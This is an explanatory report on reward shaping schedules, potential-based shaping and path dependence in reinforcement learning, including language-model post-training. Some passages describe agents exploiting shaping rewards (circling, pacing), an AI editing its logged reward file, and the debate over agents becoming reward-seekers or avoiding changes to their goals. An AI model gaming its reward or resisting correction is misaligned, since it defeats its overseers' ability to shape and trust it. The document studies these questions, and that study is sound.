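# Reward shaping schedules in reinforcement learning and the path dependence of training

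## What are reward shaping, reward schedules and path dependence?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In many tasks, rewards come so rarely that the program has little to learn from. Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards, and a reward schedule changes the rewards as training proceeds. For example, a trainer might first reward a robot for staying upright and only later for walking smoothly. Training is path dependent if its order affects how the model finally behaves.

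### An agent in a corridor

A simple example is a corridor of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10, with a door at cell 10. The learner, called the agent, starts in cell 0 and moves one cell left or right at each step. A wall behind cell 0 keeps it in the corridor. Reaching the door earns 1 and ends the episode, and every other move earns 0. The cell where the agent stands is the *state*, its move is the *action*, and the number it receives is the *reward*. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. An untrained agent might go left or right with equal probability in every cell.

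What the agent learns to maximise is the *return*, the sum of all rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey, write it as

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where γ, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight to the door has a return of 1 from cell 9, 0.9 from cell 8, and about 0.39 from cell 0. The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there, on average, under its current policy. The *advantage* of an action is how much better the agent can expect to do by taking it than the state's value would suggest.

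Many of the methods in this field adjust the policy directly, by what researchers call a policy gradient. After an episode, the update makes each action the agent took more probable if its advantage was positive and less probable if it was negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, π is the probability the policy gave to the action, and A is the estimated advantage. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. The learning rate α sets how far they move.

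The formula also explains why the corridor is hard. Its reward is *sparse*, meaning it comes only on final success. Until the agent first reaches the door, every return is 0, so there is no advantage to estimate and the parameters don't change. An agent that flips a coin at each step needs 110 moves on average to reach the door, and about 10,100 in a corridor ten times as long. A time limit makes success much rarer. If the episode ends after ten moves, only one sequence of moves succeeds, and the agent finds it in about one of every 1,024 episodes. With twenty cells to cross and twenty moves, it succeeds about once in a million episodes. Yang and colleagues describe the same exponential decay in language models that must get a long chain of reasoning steps right before receiving any reward. Even when the agent succeeds, the simplest form of the update credits each move with the return that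 followed, so after a wandering episode it reinforces some leftward moves along with the rightward ones.

### Adding reward, and changing it over time

The reward of 1 at the door is the *task reward*, which defines what the agent is meant to achieve. A *shaping reward* is any reward a designer adds during training to guide the agent. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, calls the task reward R and the shaping reward F. The agent trains on R + F, but its designers still judge it by R alone. In the corridor, F could be 0.1 for each step right and −0.1 for each step left. The reward is now *dense* because the agent also receives it for partial progress, so it can learn from its first move.

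Not every F is harmless. Suppose the designer pays 0.5 for each step right and charges nothing for steps left. With γ = 0.9, an agent in cell 9 gets a return of 1.5 by going through the door and about 2.37 by pacing between cells 8 and 9 for ever. (A theorem that Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 identifies a form of extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged.)

A *reward schedule* is a rule for changing the reward, or the weights of its parts, during training. The simplest kind keeps F fixed and varies its weight, for example by holding it at full strength for the first thousand episodes and then lowering it steadily to zero over the next thousand. Bahrpeyma distinguishes preset schedules like this from ones that respond to how well the agent is doing. A *coarse-to-fine* schedule rewards rough behaviour first and details later. In the corridor, it would begin by rewarding any arrival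 at the door and later subtract something for each wasted step. Some schedules replace one reward with another, which Bahrpeyma classes as reward replacement. He points out that the guarantees proved for added reward do not carry over to reward replacement without a separate proof.

A reward schedule is easily confused with a *curriculum*, which changes the tasks. A curriculum for the corridor would start the agent in cell 9, then in cell 8, and so on back to cell 0, with the reward always 1 at the door. In their survey, Yang and colleagues report a version of this for language models, in which training starts near the end of a worked solution and moves the starting point backwards. But usage varies. They also count as curriculum learning a method that first rewards a program for the share of tests it passes and later only for full correctness, which this report would call a reward schedule.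 Bahrpeyma keeps the two apart because a curriculum leaves the reward alone. This stricter usage is more helpful for reading experiments, because a new starting cell puts the agent in situations it might never have reached, while a new reward changes what it earns in situations it already meets.

A *learning-rate schedule* changes the step size α during training but leaves the tasks and rewards the same. In the baseline runs of *ArchSpace* (2026), a study of language-model architectures, pretraining begins with a warmup of 2,000 updates, and the rate falls to a tenth of its peak over the final 20% of updates. A high rate early in training makes early updates move the parameters further, whatever the reward. If an experimenter changes the reward and lowers the learning rate at the same time, and the early behaviour persists, the reward may be the reason, but the later updates may also have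 been too small to undo that behaviour.

### How language models fit in

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. Reward typically arrives once, at the end of the answer. According to Yang and colleagues, nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1.

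Reinforcement learning comes late in training such a model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the usual sequence for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Pretraining* teaches the model to predict the next token, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. *Midtraining* continues on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and a further 50 or 100 billion tokens accustom the model to long documents. *Post-training* follows in three steps. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) then adjusts the model directly on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, without building a separate model to predict the preferences (*Who Put the I in AI?*, 2026). Finally, reinforcement learning rewards the model for correct answers to questions whose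 results a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Each stage starts from the parameters that the previous stage left.

The order of the stages is a convention. Ettinger and colleagues also trained a variant that goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's report on six open models, the largest model goes through reinforcement learning before supervised fine-tuning. The team trained a separate expert for each of five domains, merged the five into one model, and then used supervised fine-tuning to repair the remaining gaps. What each stage passes to the next still matters because, as in the corridor example, reinforcement learning cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, describes reinforcement learning as reshaping the attempts a model already makes.

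For the reinforcement-learning stage many developers use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). A standard policy-gradient method needs an estimate of each state's value, and for language models that typically means training a second network as large as the first. GRPO avoids this. The model answers the same question several times, and the average reward of the group stands in for the value:

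$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the answer gets that advantage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with five answers, three right and two wrong, for a mean reward of 0.6. Each right answer has an advantage of about +0.73 and each wrong one about −1.10. If all five answers are wrong, their rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, so the group contributes no learning and the sparse-reward problem returns.

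### What a "large" early reward can mean

Rewarding a learner heavily at the start of training can mean giving it a large bonus, weighting one part of the reward heavily relative to the others, or making large changes to the policy. In the plain update given earlier, these are nearly the same. Multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies every advantage by ten, so the parameters move as far as they would with ten times the learning rate.

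GRPO breaks the connection between the scale of the rewards and the size of the update because it divides by the rewards' spread. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case, in which two answers to a question can each earn one point for each of two qualities. The advantages are −0.7071 and +0.7071 whether the totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. When the other answer scores 0, an answer with both qualities therefore gets no stronger push than an answer with one. The training recipe in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of the earlier OLMo 2 model, sets the reward at ten times the checker's score, but GRPO's formula cancels the factor of ten.

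Adjusting the reward weights doesn't reliably control what the model learns either. Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than another, the model often concentrates on the easy one regardless of the weights. They got better results by giving the reward for the easy objective only after the model reached a threshold on the hard one.

A small reward can also affect training as strongly as a large one. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language-model agents on household tasks in a text simulation, with a reward of 10 for success and a small shaping reward, weighted by λ, for correctly predicting what the agent would observe next. When every attempt in a group fails, the task reward is identical across the group, and most of the remaining variation can come from the shaping reward. λ then appears in both the numerator and the denominator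 of the GRPO formula and cancels. Wang tried λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The amplified advantages were between about 7 and 9 in all three runs, and the agents ended each run with a success rate of 1% or less. The cancellation holds only while the shaping reward dominates the group's spread. Within that range, cutting the weight to a tenth does not weaken the push on the policy, so the weights in a schedule may not show how strong an early reward is.

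### Path dependence

Path dependence is how much a trained model depends on the order and details of its training, beyond the total content of that training. If two models go through the same stages in opposite orders and end up behaving differently, their training was path dependent. Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) argue in *Path Dependence in ML Inductive Biases* that when path dependence is high, small changes to the training process can alter how the final model behaves in unfamiliar situations, and interventions early in training can have strong effects.

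An order effect can favour the data that comes last rather than first. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) describes pairs of fine-tuning runs that differed only in the order of two blocks of data. Both runs in a pair used the same examples, the same number of steps and the same seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices). For one pair of data sources, putting a particular source last raised the score on a target task by 7.75 percentage points compared with shuffling the two together.

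Such a clean comparison is harder to arrange in reinforcement learning, because the policy generates its own training data. An early reward changes the agent's behavior, which determines the experiences it learns from under a later reward. Reward schedules therefore raise the question of path dependence, which is whether the earlier reward still affects the agent after the designer changes it.

With a small change to the corridor, the answer could go either way. Suppose there is a second door at cell 0, the agent starts in cell 5, and the left door gives a reward of 2 and the right door a reward of 1. Early in training, the designer also gives a bonus for each step right, then removes it. If by then the agent steps right with probability 0.6 in every cell, it still reaches the left door in about one episode in nine, often enough to learn that this door gives the larger reward. If the probability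 has reached 0.99, the agent reaches the left door roughly once in ten billion episodes, so it will keep walking right throughout any training run of realistic length, even though the bonus is gone and the left door gives more reward.

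## How far does the comparison with sculpture hold?

The psychologist B. F. Skinner, who studied how rewards change animal behaviour, compared training to modelling clay. Seventy years later Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, compared it to chiselling. The difference matters for path dependence because a sculptor can push clay back to where it was but can't put back a chip of stone. If training resembles modelling clay, a later reward can undo what an earlier one did, but if it resembles chiselling stone, the early rewards limit everything that follows.

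### Skinner's clay

In *How to Teach Animals* (1951), a short guide for readers of Scientific American, Skinner wrote that rewards let a trainer shape behaviour "almost as a sculptor shapes a lump of clay". This was the first use of the term "shaping" in print, according to Peterson's *The World's First Look at Shaping* (2001). Peterson's *A day of great illumination* (2004) traces the practice to the top floor of a Minneapolis flour mill in 1943, where Skinner first shaped an animal's behaviour by hand, teaching a pigeon to bowl by swatting a small wooden ball at toy pins.

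The method is *successive approximation*. The trainer rewards a crude version of the wanted behaviour, then raises the standard in small steps. One of Skinner's examples is teaching a dog to touch the handle of a low cupboard with its nose. The trainer first pairs a clicking noise with food until the click works as a reward on its own. The trainer can then reward the dog immediately, which matters because a delay of even one second destroys much of a reward's effect. If the dog sits still, the trainer clicks at any movement. Once it moves about, the trainer clicks only when it turns towards the cupboard. When it faces the cupboard most of the time, the trainer clicks only when it steps closer, and when it stands close, only when it moves its nose towards the handle. Skinner estimated that a beginner would need about five minutes.

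The trainer can also go too fast. If the clicks stop for too long while the dog is learning to approach the cupboard, it may stop facing the cupboard as well. Skinner advises the trainer to "go back and pick it up". Psychologists call this fading of unrewarded behaviour *extinction*.

Tong, Murthy and Reddy (2025), in *Adaptive algorithms for shaping behavior*, reproduced the problem in simulation. Their student has to perform a fixed sequence of actions, and one wrong action ends the attempt. The teacher rewards a short run of correct actions at first and then demands longer ones. (They call this a curriculum, but by the stricter usage it is a reward schedule, since what changes is the point at which the reward comes.) The student's chance of getting step i right is

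$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q_i + \varepsilon)}}$$

where q, initially zero, is what the student has learned about that step, and ε is its innate tendency to get a step right. Suppose the student has mastered five steps and the teacher now demands six. The student performs the five, usually fails the sixth and gets nothing. Its learned values begin to fall, starting with the latest steps and spreading back to the earliest. If it soon succeeds at step six, a wave of reinforcement follows and repairs the damage.

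A simple teacher, which raised the standard whenever the student's success rate passed a threshold, worked well as long as an untrained student had more than about a 15% chance at each new step. Below that, it failed abruptly. This cutoff falls between guessing among six equally likely actions and guessing among seven. Tong and colleagues then computed near-optimal teaching strategies, which returned to easier levels whenever the student's success rate dropped sharply, roughly as Skinner told dog owners to do. These strategies still worked when the untrained chance was 12%.

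This result counts against the idea that early training constrains later training. Early lessons don't last in these simulations, where a run of failures at step six can erase what the agent learned in steps one to five.

In comparing behaviour to clay, Skinner claimed only that it is shaped continuously. He wrote in his 1953 textbook, *Science and Human Behavior*, that we can always follow the process back to the original lump, in stages "as small as we wish". The finished behaviour may look entirely new, but a full record of the training would show no moment at which it suddenly appeared. It doesn't follow that a trainer could lead the animal back through the same stages. Carving marble is also continuous, but it can't be undone. Skinner's instructions to trainers are better evidence that behaviour can be reworked. He told owners to stop rewarding a dog's first trick, and wait until the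 dog gave it up, before teaching a second, and he plainly expected this to work.

Skinner was sometimes more confident than his evidence allowed. Peterson thinks he had probably never trained a dog this way when he wrote the article. In 1952 a writer from LOOK magazine challenged him by bringing him a young Dalmatian named Agnes and asking him to make her run up a wall. Skinner put horizontal stripes on the wall to judge the height of her jumps, rewarded higher and higher ones, and had her running up the wall within twenty minutes. Peterson puts some of this down to luck, because Dalmatians are keen jumpers and other breeds might not have managed it. The comparison with shapeless clay is therefore imperfect, because Agnes's existing tendencies probably helped Skinner shape her behavior.

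### Turner's chisel

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner wrote that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Turner was arguing against the common assumption that a very capable agent trained by reinforcement learning will come to want reward for its own sake. An agent that did want this would reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward.

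Turner's main example is an AI whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. Each press triggers an update that strengthens whatever in the network led to the action, such as a rule for grabbing trash that appears in the middle of the visual field. If the AI later works out what the button does, it could press the button itself. Turner sees no reason why it would, because the earlier updates strengthened only computations about trash.

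The policy-gradient formula fits this account because reward enters it only through the advantage. In the simplest case, the policy maps states to actions and does not take reward as an input, so deleting the reward function after training would not change the agent's behavior.

Turner therefore treats reward as a reinforcement schedule for building the right computations rather than a statement of what is good. Reward shaping is the clearest case where practitioners already think this way. An online comment, *How can reward be unnecessary as a ground-truth signal about alignment*, gives the example of teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs. The trainer gives the dog a shaping reward for lifting its front paws slightly. This reward is useful because of how it changes the dog, even though nobody values slightly lifted paws.

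### Replies to Turner

Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, accepts most of the argument but compares reinforcement learning to breeding rather than carving. Ringer likens it to asking a hundred dogs to sit, breeding from the ones that do and killing the rest. This eventually produces a dog that sits on command, although no dog was ever given a biscuit. Ringer applies this to CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. Rewarding it for reaching the coin had selected equally for "go to the coin" and "go right", because both led to the coin in training. Agnes may have been a similar case. Peterson suspects that she learned to jump at the stripes, which Skinner had put there only for his own use.

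Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, extended the selection view in December 2025 by asking which motives would cause their own selection. An AI might, for example, want a high number in the file where the trainers log its reward. If it edits the file, but training uses a different copy of the number, the edit won't lead training to strengthen the motive. But if its best option is to pass the tests, which raises both copies, training will strengthen the motive along with the behaviour.

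Breeding is a misleading comparison in one respect, because a breeder picks among many complete dogs, while a policy gradient method repeatedly alters a single network. The policies it can reach next therefore depend on the current one. A policy that would score very well may never appear if all the policies between it and the current one score badly.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether training would produce reward-seeking anyway. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to Turner that once an agent understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to outscore trying to complete the task, so training should favour reward-seeking over time. Turner argues that the agent learns to care about trash before it has any notion of reward, and that by the time it understands reward, it will avoid experiences that would change what it cares about.

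Steven Byrnes defended a version of this in the same discussion. Lukas Finnveden added that the early goal could survive if task and reward agree almost perfectly, except in rare situations that the agent can avoid. If they differ slightly all the time, the agent can nearly always score a little higher by working out what its overseer will reward, and each success reinforces that behaviour. Byrnes agreed, other things being equal, but said that other parts of the training method, such as regularisation (a penalty that favours some parameter settings over others), could still lead to the policy with the slightly lower score. They were in effect debating path dependence, since the question was whether a goal the agent learned early can withstand a weak but constant later pressure. Nobody in the exchange had an experiment that could settle it.

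Turner's claim also covers fewer agents than the title suggests. In 2023 Turner added a note that the essay concerns model-free policy gradients, which don't learn a model of the world for planning. An agent that plans by predicting each option's reward does use reward to choose, and may change course as soon as its predictions change.

Even a policy gradient can produce something similar if the policy has a memory. Suppose an agent is trained in many two-door corridors, with the larger reward sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, and can see the rewards from its previous attempts. It could learn to try both doors and stay with the better one. If the designer then swapped the rewards, the agent could switch doors without any change to its parameters. Language models are a further complication because they are trained on a great deal of text about reward before reinforcement learning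 begins. The order that Turner's argument relies on, trash first and reward later, therefore need not hold for them. The 2022 essay left that case open.

### Clay or stone?

Skinner argued that complex behaviour develops gradually, and Turner argued that reward works by altering the learner. Neither was writing about whether training can be undone. The contrast between the materials is still useful, as long as one doesn't expect a network to behave like the same material throughout.

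Every network is like clay in one respect, because its parameters are numbers that a later update can change back. But the agent in the two-door corridor is easy to rework only while it still sometimes reaches the left door. Once it almost never does, reworking it is nearly as hard as reworking stone.

Experiments can replace the metaphor with three questions.

To test whether a later stage can restore what an earlier one removed, an experimenter could take the agent that always walks right, remove the bonus, and train it until it finds the left door again or the computing budget runs out. Comparing it with a fresh agent given the same further training would show how much the bonus had set the first agent back. The answer needs a time limit, because Tong and colleagues note that a student whose early steps have undergone extinction may eventually learn the whole sequence, but only after a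 very large number of trials and with no benefit from its earlier lessons.

Early training may limit what later training can achieve, just as a carver who has cut the block too narrow can't give the figure an outstretched arm, even with a finer chisel. Suppose a robot earns reward only for staying upright and learns to stand with locked knees. When a reward for smooth walking replaces the old one, the robot may settle into a stiff shuffle, because every small change to the shuffle makes it fall. It has lost no ability, so testing whether lost abilities can be restored would not reveal the problem. The relevant measure is how well it finally walks compared with a robot that had both rewards from the beginning.

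Clay dries as the sculptor works, and training may similarly change how a network responds to further training. Turner suggests in a footnote that networks learn most easily by extending what they have already learned. For example, someone who already runs from wolves needs only one fright from a bear to start running from large furry animals in general. If this is right, early training changes the effect of later rewards, even when it has left no visible trace in behaviour. Researchers could test this by giving the same new task to two agents that behave alike but have different training histories, and seeing whether one learns it faster.

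### Where the comparison fails

A sculptor normally has a figure in mind, but shaping can proceed without one. In Skinner's example, a busy mother ignores her child's quiet calls but answers when it raises its voice. As she gets used to the new volume, she begins to respond only to louder calls, so the child becomes louder still. She is raising the standard step by step, as the trainer does with the dog's head, though she never wanted the result. Designers of reward schedules do have a target, but their rewards can reinforce things they never considered, as with Agnes and the stripes.

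The comparison's larger failure is that a sculptor can work on any part of the figure at any time, while a trainer can reward only what the learner does. This is why Skinner's trainer must wait for a sitting dog to move. An agent's present behaviour therefore determines which rewards can affect it.

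## When does extra reward leave the goal of training unchanged?

A learner can collect extra reward without doing what the designer added it for. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated cyclist to balance and then to ride to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote their report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On every lap, it received reward while it faced the goal and no penalty while it faced away.

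The agent had learned a good policy for the task reward R plus the shaping reward F, but that policy was poor for R alone. A year later, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), the paper that Klassen's slides explain, showed which shaping rewards can never cause this problem.

### Paying for changes in potential

Their solution gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and pays the agent the discounted change in potential at each step:

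$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here s is the state the agent leaves and s′ the one it enters. With a shaping reward of this form, a policy is best for R + F exactly when it is best for R. This holds for any potential the designer chooses, even a poor one.

The proof takes a few lines. Follow the agent along any path and add up its discounted shaping rewards over T steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

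The first step contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens to every potential between the first and last states, so the sum telescopes to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks towards zero as the path gets longer. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to the return of every policy and can't change how the policies rank. Nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal, as Klassen points out.

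Suppose the agent in the corridor from the first section starts in cell 7, three steps from the door, with γ = 0.9. Let the potential be minus the distance to the door, so that it is −3 in cell 7 and 0 at the door. Walking straight to the door earns shaping rewards of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, whose discounted sum is 3. If the agent instead steps forward and then back, it earns 1.2 and then −0.7, which comes to 0.57 after discounting. It is now back in cell 7 two steps later, so the 3 it can still collect by walking to the door is worth only 2.43 when discounted to the start. The extra 0.57 exactly offsets this loss, and the total is still 3. An agent that paces between cells 7 and 8 forever also collects a discounted total of 3.

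A bonus of 1 for each step right, with no charge for steps left, has the same flaw as the cyclist's reward:

| Reward the agent trains on | Walk to the door | Pace for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.81 | 0 |
| Task reward plus potential-based shaping | 3.81 | 3 |
| Task reward plus 1 per step right | 3.52 | 5.26 |

Potential-based shaping keeps the door's lead at 0.81, just as it was. Under the simple bonus, pacing wins.

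### In what sense no other form will do

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without assumptions about the task, only the potential form guarantees that added reward won't make a worse policy look best. Other kinds of added reward may still be harmless in some tasks.

Suppose the designer adds a reward of 0.1 for each step right and no penalty for steps left. This bonus can't be derived from any potential, yet it leaves the best policy in the corridor unchanged. From cell 9, going through the door earns 1.1, while pacing back and forth forever earns about 0.47. But if the reward at the door were 0.3 instead of 1, going through would earn only 0.4, and the agent would do better to pace. The designer therefore needs to know roughly how large the door's reward is to use this bonus safely.

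*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends the necessity result to designers who have certain kinds of knowledge about how actions lead from one state to another. Potential shaping is still the only safe addition for them. More reward changes are safe when the designer is working with one particular task. Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterise the full set of changes that preserve the best policies of a given task.

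The γ in the shaping formula must also be the discount factor the learner uses. A reward of 0.1 for each step right and −0.1 for each step left is a difference of potentials if γ is 1. If γ is 0.9 it isn't, because walking from cell 7 to the door then collects 0.27 in shaping reward, while pacing back and forth forever collects 0.05. This mismatch happens to favour the door, but the shaping reward is no longer guaranteed to leave the goal unchanged.

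### A potential is a starting point

A safe potential may still be useless. The ideal potential for each state is its value under the best policy, which in the corridor is 1 in cell 9, 0.9 in cell 8 and 0.81 in cell 7. With these potentials, every step right earns exactly 0 in total, even the last, because the door's reward of 1 cancels the potential of cell 9. A step left from cell 8 earns −0.17. The agent no longer has to look ahead, because the immediate reward shows which move is best.

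Nobody has these values before training, so Ng and colleagues used guesses. Klassen describes one of their tests, a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step gave a reward of −1, and a move went as intended with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. Ng and colleagues estimated that each attempted step brings the agent about 0.8 of a step closer to the goal, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. They also tried half that potential. In a harder version, the agent had to pick up numbered flags in order, and the potential depended on how many it already had. They report that such potentials can cut learning time substantially.

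Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note first published in 2003, explains what the potential does to the learner. The argument concerns Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each action in each state. The entry estimates the return from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the learner moves the entry towards what it has just seen:

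$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

Suppose one such learner receives potential-based shaping and starts with zeros in its table, while another gets no shaping but starts with Φ(s) in every entry for state s. In the second learner's first update, the entry for the next state adds γΦ(s′) and the current entry subtracts Φ(s). The result, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), is the shaping reward F that the first learner received. Both tables therefore change by the same amount, and by induction this holds for every shared experience. The tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so both learners rank the actions identically. If they choose actions by the differences between entries, as nearly all learners of this kind do, they also behave identically.

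So for a learner that stores its values in a table, potential-based shaping amounts to a choice of initial guesses. Q-learning reaches the correct values from any initial guesses, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and reduces its learning rate suitably. Shaping therefore doesn't change the final values, which makes this a clear case of training without path dependence, but the result assumes unlimited training.

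When training is limited, the initial values can matter a great deal. Wiewiora warns that if they are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the size of the task before it first finds a goal. In deterministic tasks, high initial values reduce this to polynomial time. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that even the ideal potential can fail. On a 25-by-25 grid, a Q-learner given this potential had not converged after 100,000 steps when its table entries started at 1 or at −1. When they started at 0, it converged quickly, though its performance took longer to stabilize.

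Under the ideal potential, the correct action is worth 0 and every other action is worth less. If the values in the table start at 1, every action the agent tries turns out worse than its initial value, so the agent has to try them all, perhaps several times. If the values start at −1, a mediocre action worth −0.1 looks much better than the untried ones, and the agent repeats it. Müller and Kudenko propose adding a constant to the potential of every state where the episode doesn't end. This corrects the mismatch with the initial values without changing the designer's preferences among those states.

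Potential-based shaping affects a policy-gradient learner only through errors in its advantage estimates. Shaping lowers the value of a state and of each action there by the same amount, Φ(s), so an action's advantage, which is the difference between the two, stays the same. A learner that knew the advantages exactly would make the same updates with or without shaping. In practice the estimates always contain errors, so shaping can help or harm learning.

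### Potentials that change during training

A fixed potential isn't yet a schedule. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the theorem to potentials that change while the agent learns. Some researchers had believed that an agent could not settle on a policy until its potential had settled. Devlin and Kudenko proved that it can, if each potential is the one in force when the agent arrived in that state:

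$$F(s, t, s', t') = \gamma\,\Phi(s', t') - \Phi(s, t)$$

The agent arrives in s at time t and in s′ at time t′. When it next moves, the formula subtracts Φ(s′, t′), the same number it added on arrival, even if the designer has since changed the potential of s′. The sum therefore still telescopes, so every policy again gains the same constant. Devlin and Kudenko illustrated this with potentials that varied at random and never converged.

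Shaping with a fixed potential is equivalent to changing the agent's initial values, but this equivalence fails if the potential changes during training, because initial values can't account for later changes. A changing potential can keep influencing the agent's exploration throughout training. For a single agent that stores its values in a table, the effect is temporary, and the agent still converges to the best policy under the usual conditions.

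When several agents learn together, shaping can have a lasting effect on which policies they learn. Potential-based shaping preserves the *Nash equilibria*, the combinations of policies in which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. But a game may have several equilibria, and a change in exploration can lead the agents to a different one. In a standard example, the first agent picks one of two routes. One gives a reward of 9 whatever happens next. The other gives 10 if both agents then choose the same action and −10 if they don't. Both 9 and 10 are possible equilibrium outcomes. Agents that haven't yet learned to coordinate do better on the safe route, and an early potential that favours it might keep them there, even though it leaves each agent's goal unchanged.

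Designers often phase shaping out more crudely, by multiplying F by a weight β that falls from 1 to 0. If β changes during an episode, the cancellation is incomplete. Writing out the sum and collecting the terms for each state gives

$$\sum_t \gamma^t \beta_t F_t = -\beta_0\,\Phi(s_0) + \sum_t \gamma^{t+1}(\beta_t - \beta_{t+1})\,\Phi(s_{t+1})$$

The last sum depends on which states the agent visits, so it can raise the return of one policy more than another's. Suppose that in the corridor β is 1 on the first step, 0.5 on the second and 0 after that. Shaping now adds 1.70 to the return for walking to the door and 0.89 for pacing, instead of 3 to both. The agent does better by being in a state of high potential while the weight falls, because it has already received the reward for getting there and later shaping rewards will never subtract all of it.

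The designer can easily avoid this error in two ways. One is to change β only between episodes, so that β_t − β_{t+1} is always zero while the agent is acting. The other is to treat β_tΦ as the changing potential and add γβ_{t+1}Φ(s_{t+1}) − β_tΦ(s_t) to the reward, which is Devlin and Kudenko's form. The error is mainly a concern when β changes abruptly in the middle of an episode. It hardly matters if β falls slowly. When β takes a million steps to reach zero, the leftover sum in the eleven-cell corridor is below 0.0001.

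None of this applies to a schedule that later adds a new objective. A designer who starts penalizing a robot for jerky movement usually intends to change which policy is best, and potential-based shaping cannot do that.

### What happens when an episode ends

The telescoping sum leaves a term for the last state, γᵀΦ(s_T). This term vanishes in an endless task but remains in an episode that stops after T steps. Since the agent's actions determine where the episode stops, the term can change the best policy. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. For any γ above about 0.1, the shaped agent prefers the state with no reward.

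An earlier attempted fix, also by Grześ, set the shaping reward for the final step to zero. This fails because the states just before the end can have the same unequal potentials. Setting the *potential* of the final state to zero does work, because the shaping reward on the last step then cancels whatever potential the agent has gained or lost. The rule applies wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. A state that ends one episode because time ran out can keep its ordinary potential in another episode where the agent passes through it.

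Subtracting the potential at the end of an episode can make the reward for reaching the goal negative. If the potential just before the goal is 9 and the goal's own reward is 1, the agent receives −8 for reaching it. The total reward over the episode still favours reaching the goal, but an agent that hasn't yet learned this may start to avoid it. Müller and Kudenko therefore advise keeping the potential below the reward for the goal, with an adjustment for the initial values. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) follows this advice. A small vision language model compares pairs of images and judges which is closer to the goal, and a second network learns a potential from these judgements. The reward for the goal is 1, so Müller and Kudenko cap the potential at 0.9, and they set it to zero wherever an episode ends. Mistaken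 judgements should then slow the agent down without giving it a wrong goal.

### Advice that isn't a potential

People often find it easier to say which moves look good than to assign a number to every state. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn such advice into potential-based shaping. During training, the agent adjusts a learned potential until its discounted changes match the advice. Because this potential depends on the action as well as the state, it shifts the values of different actions by different amounts, and the agent has to undo the shift before comparing them. Harutyunyan and colleagues concluded that the agent had to undo only the initial potential, which was zero, so no correction was needed.

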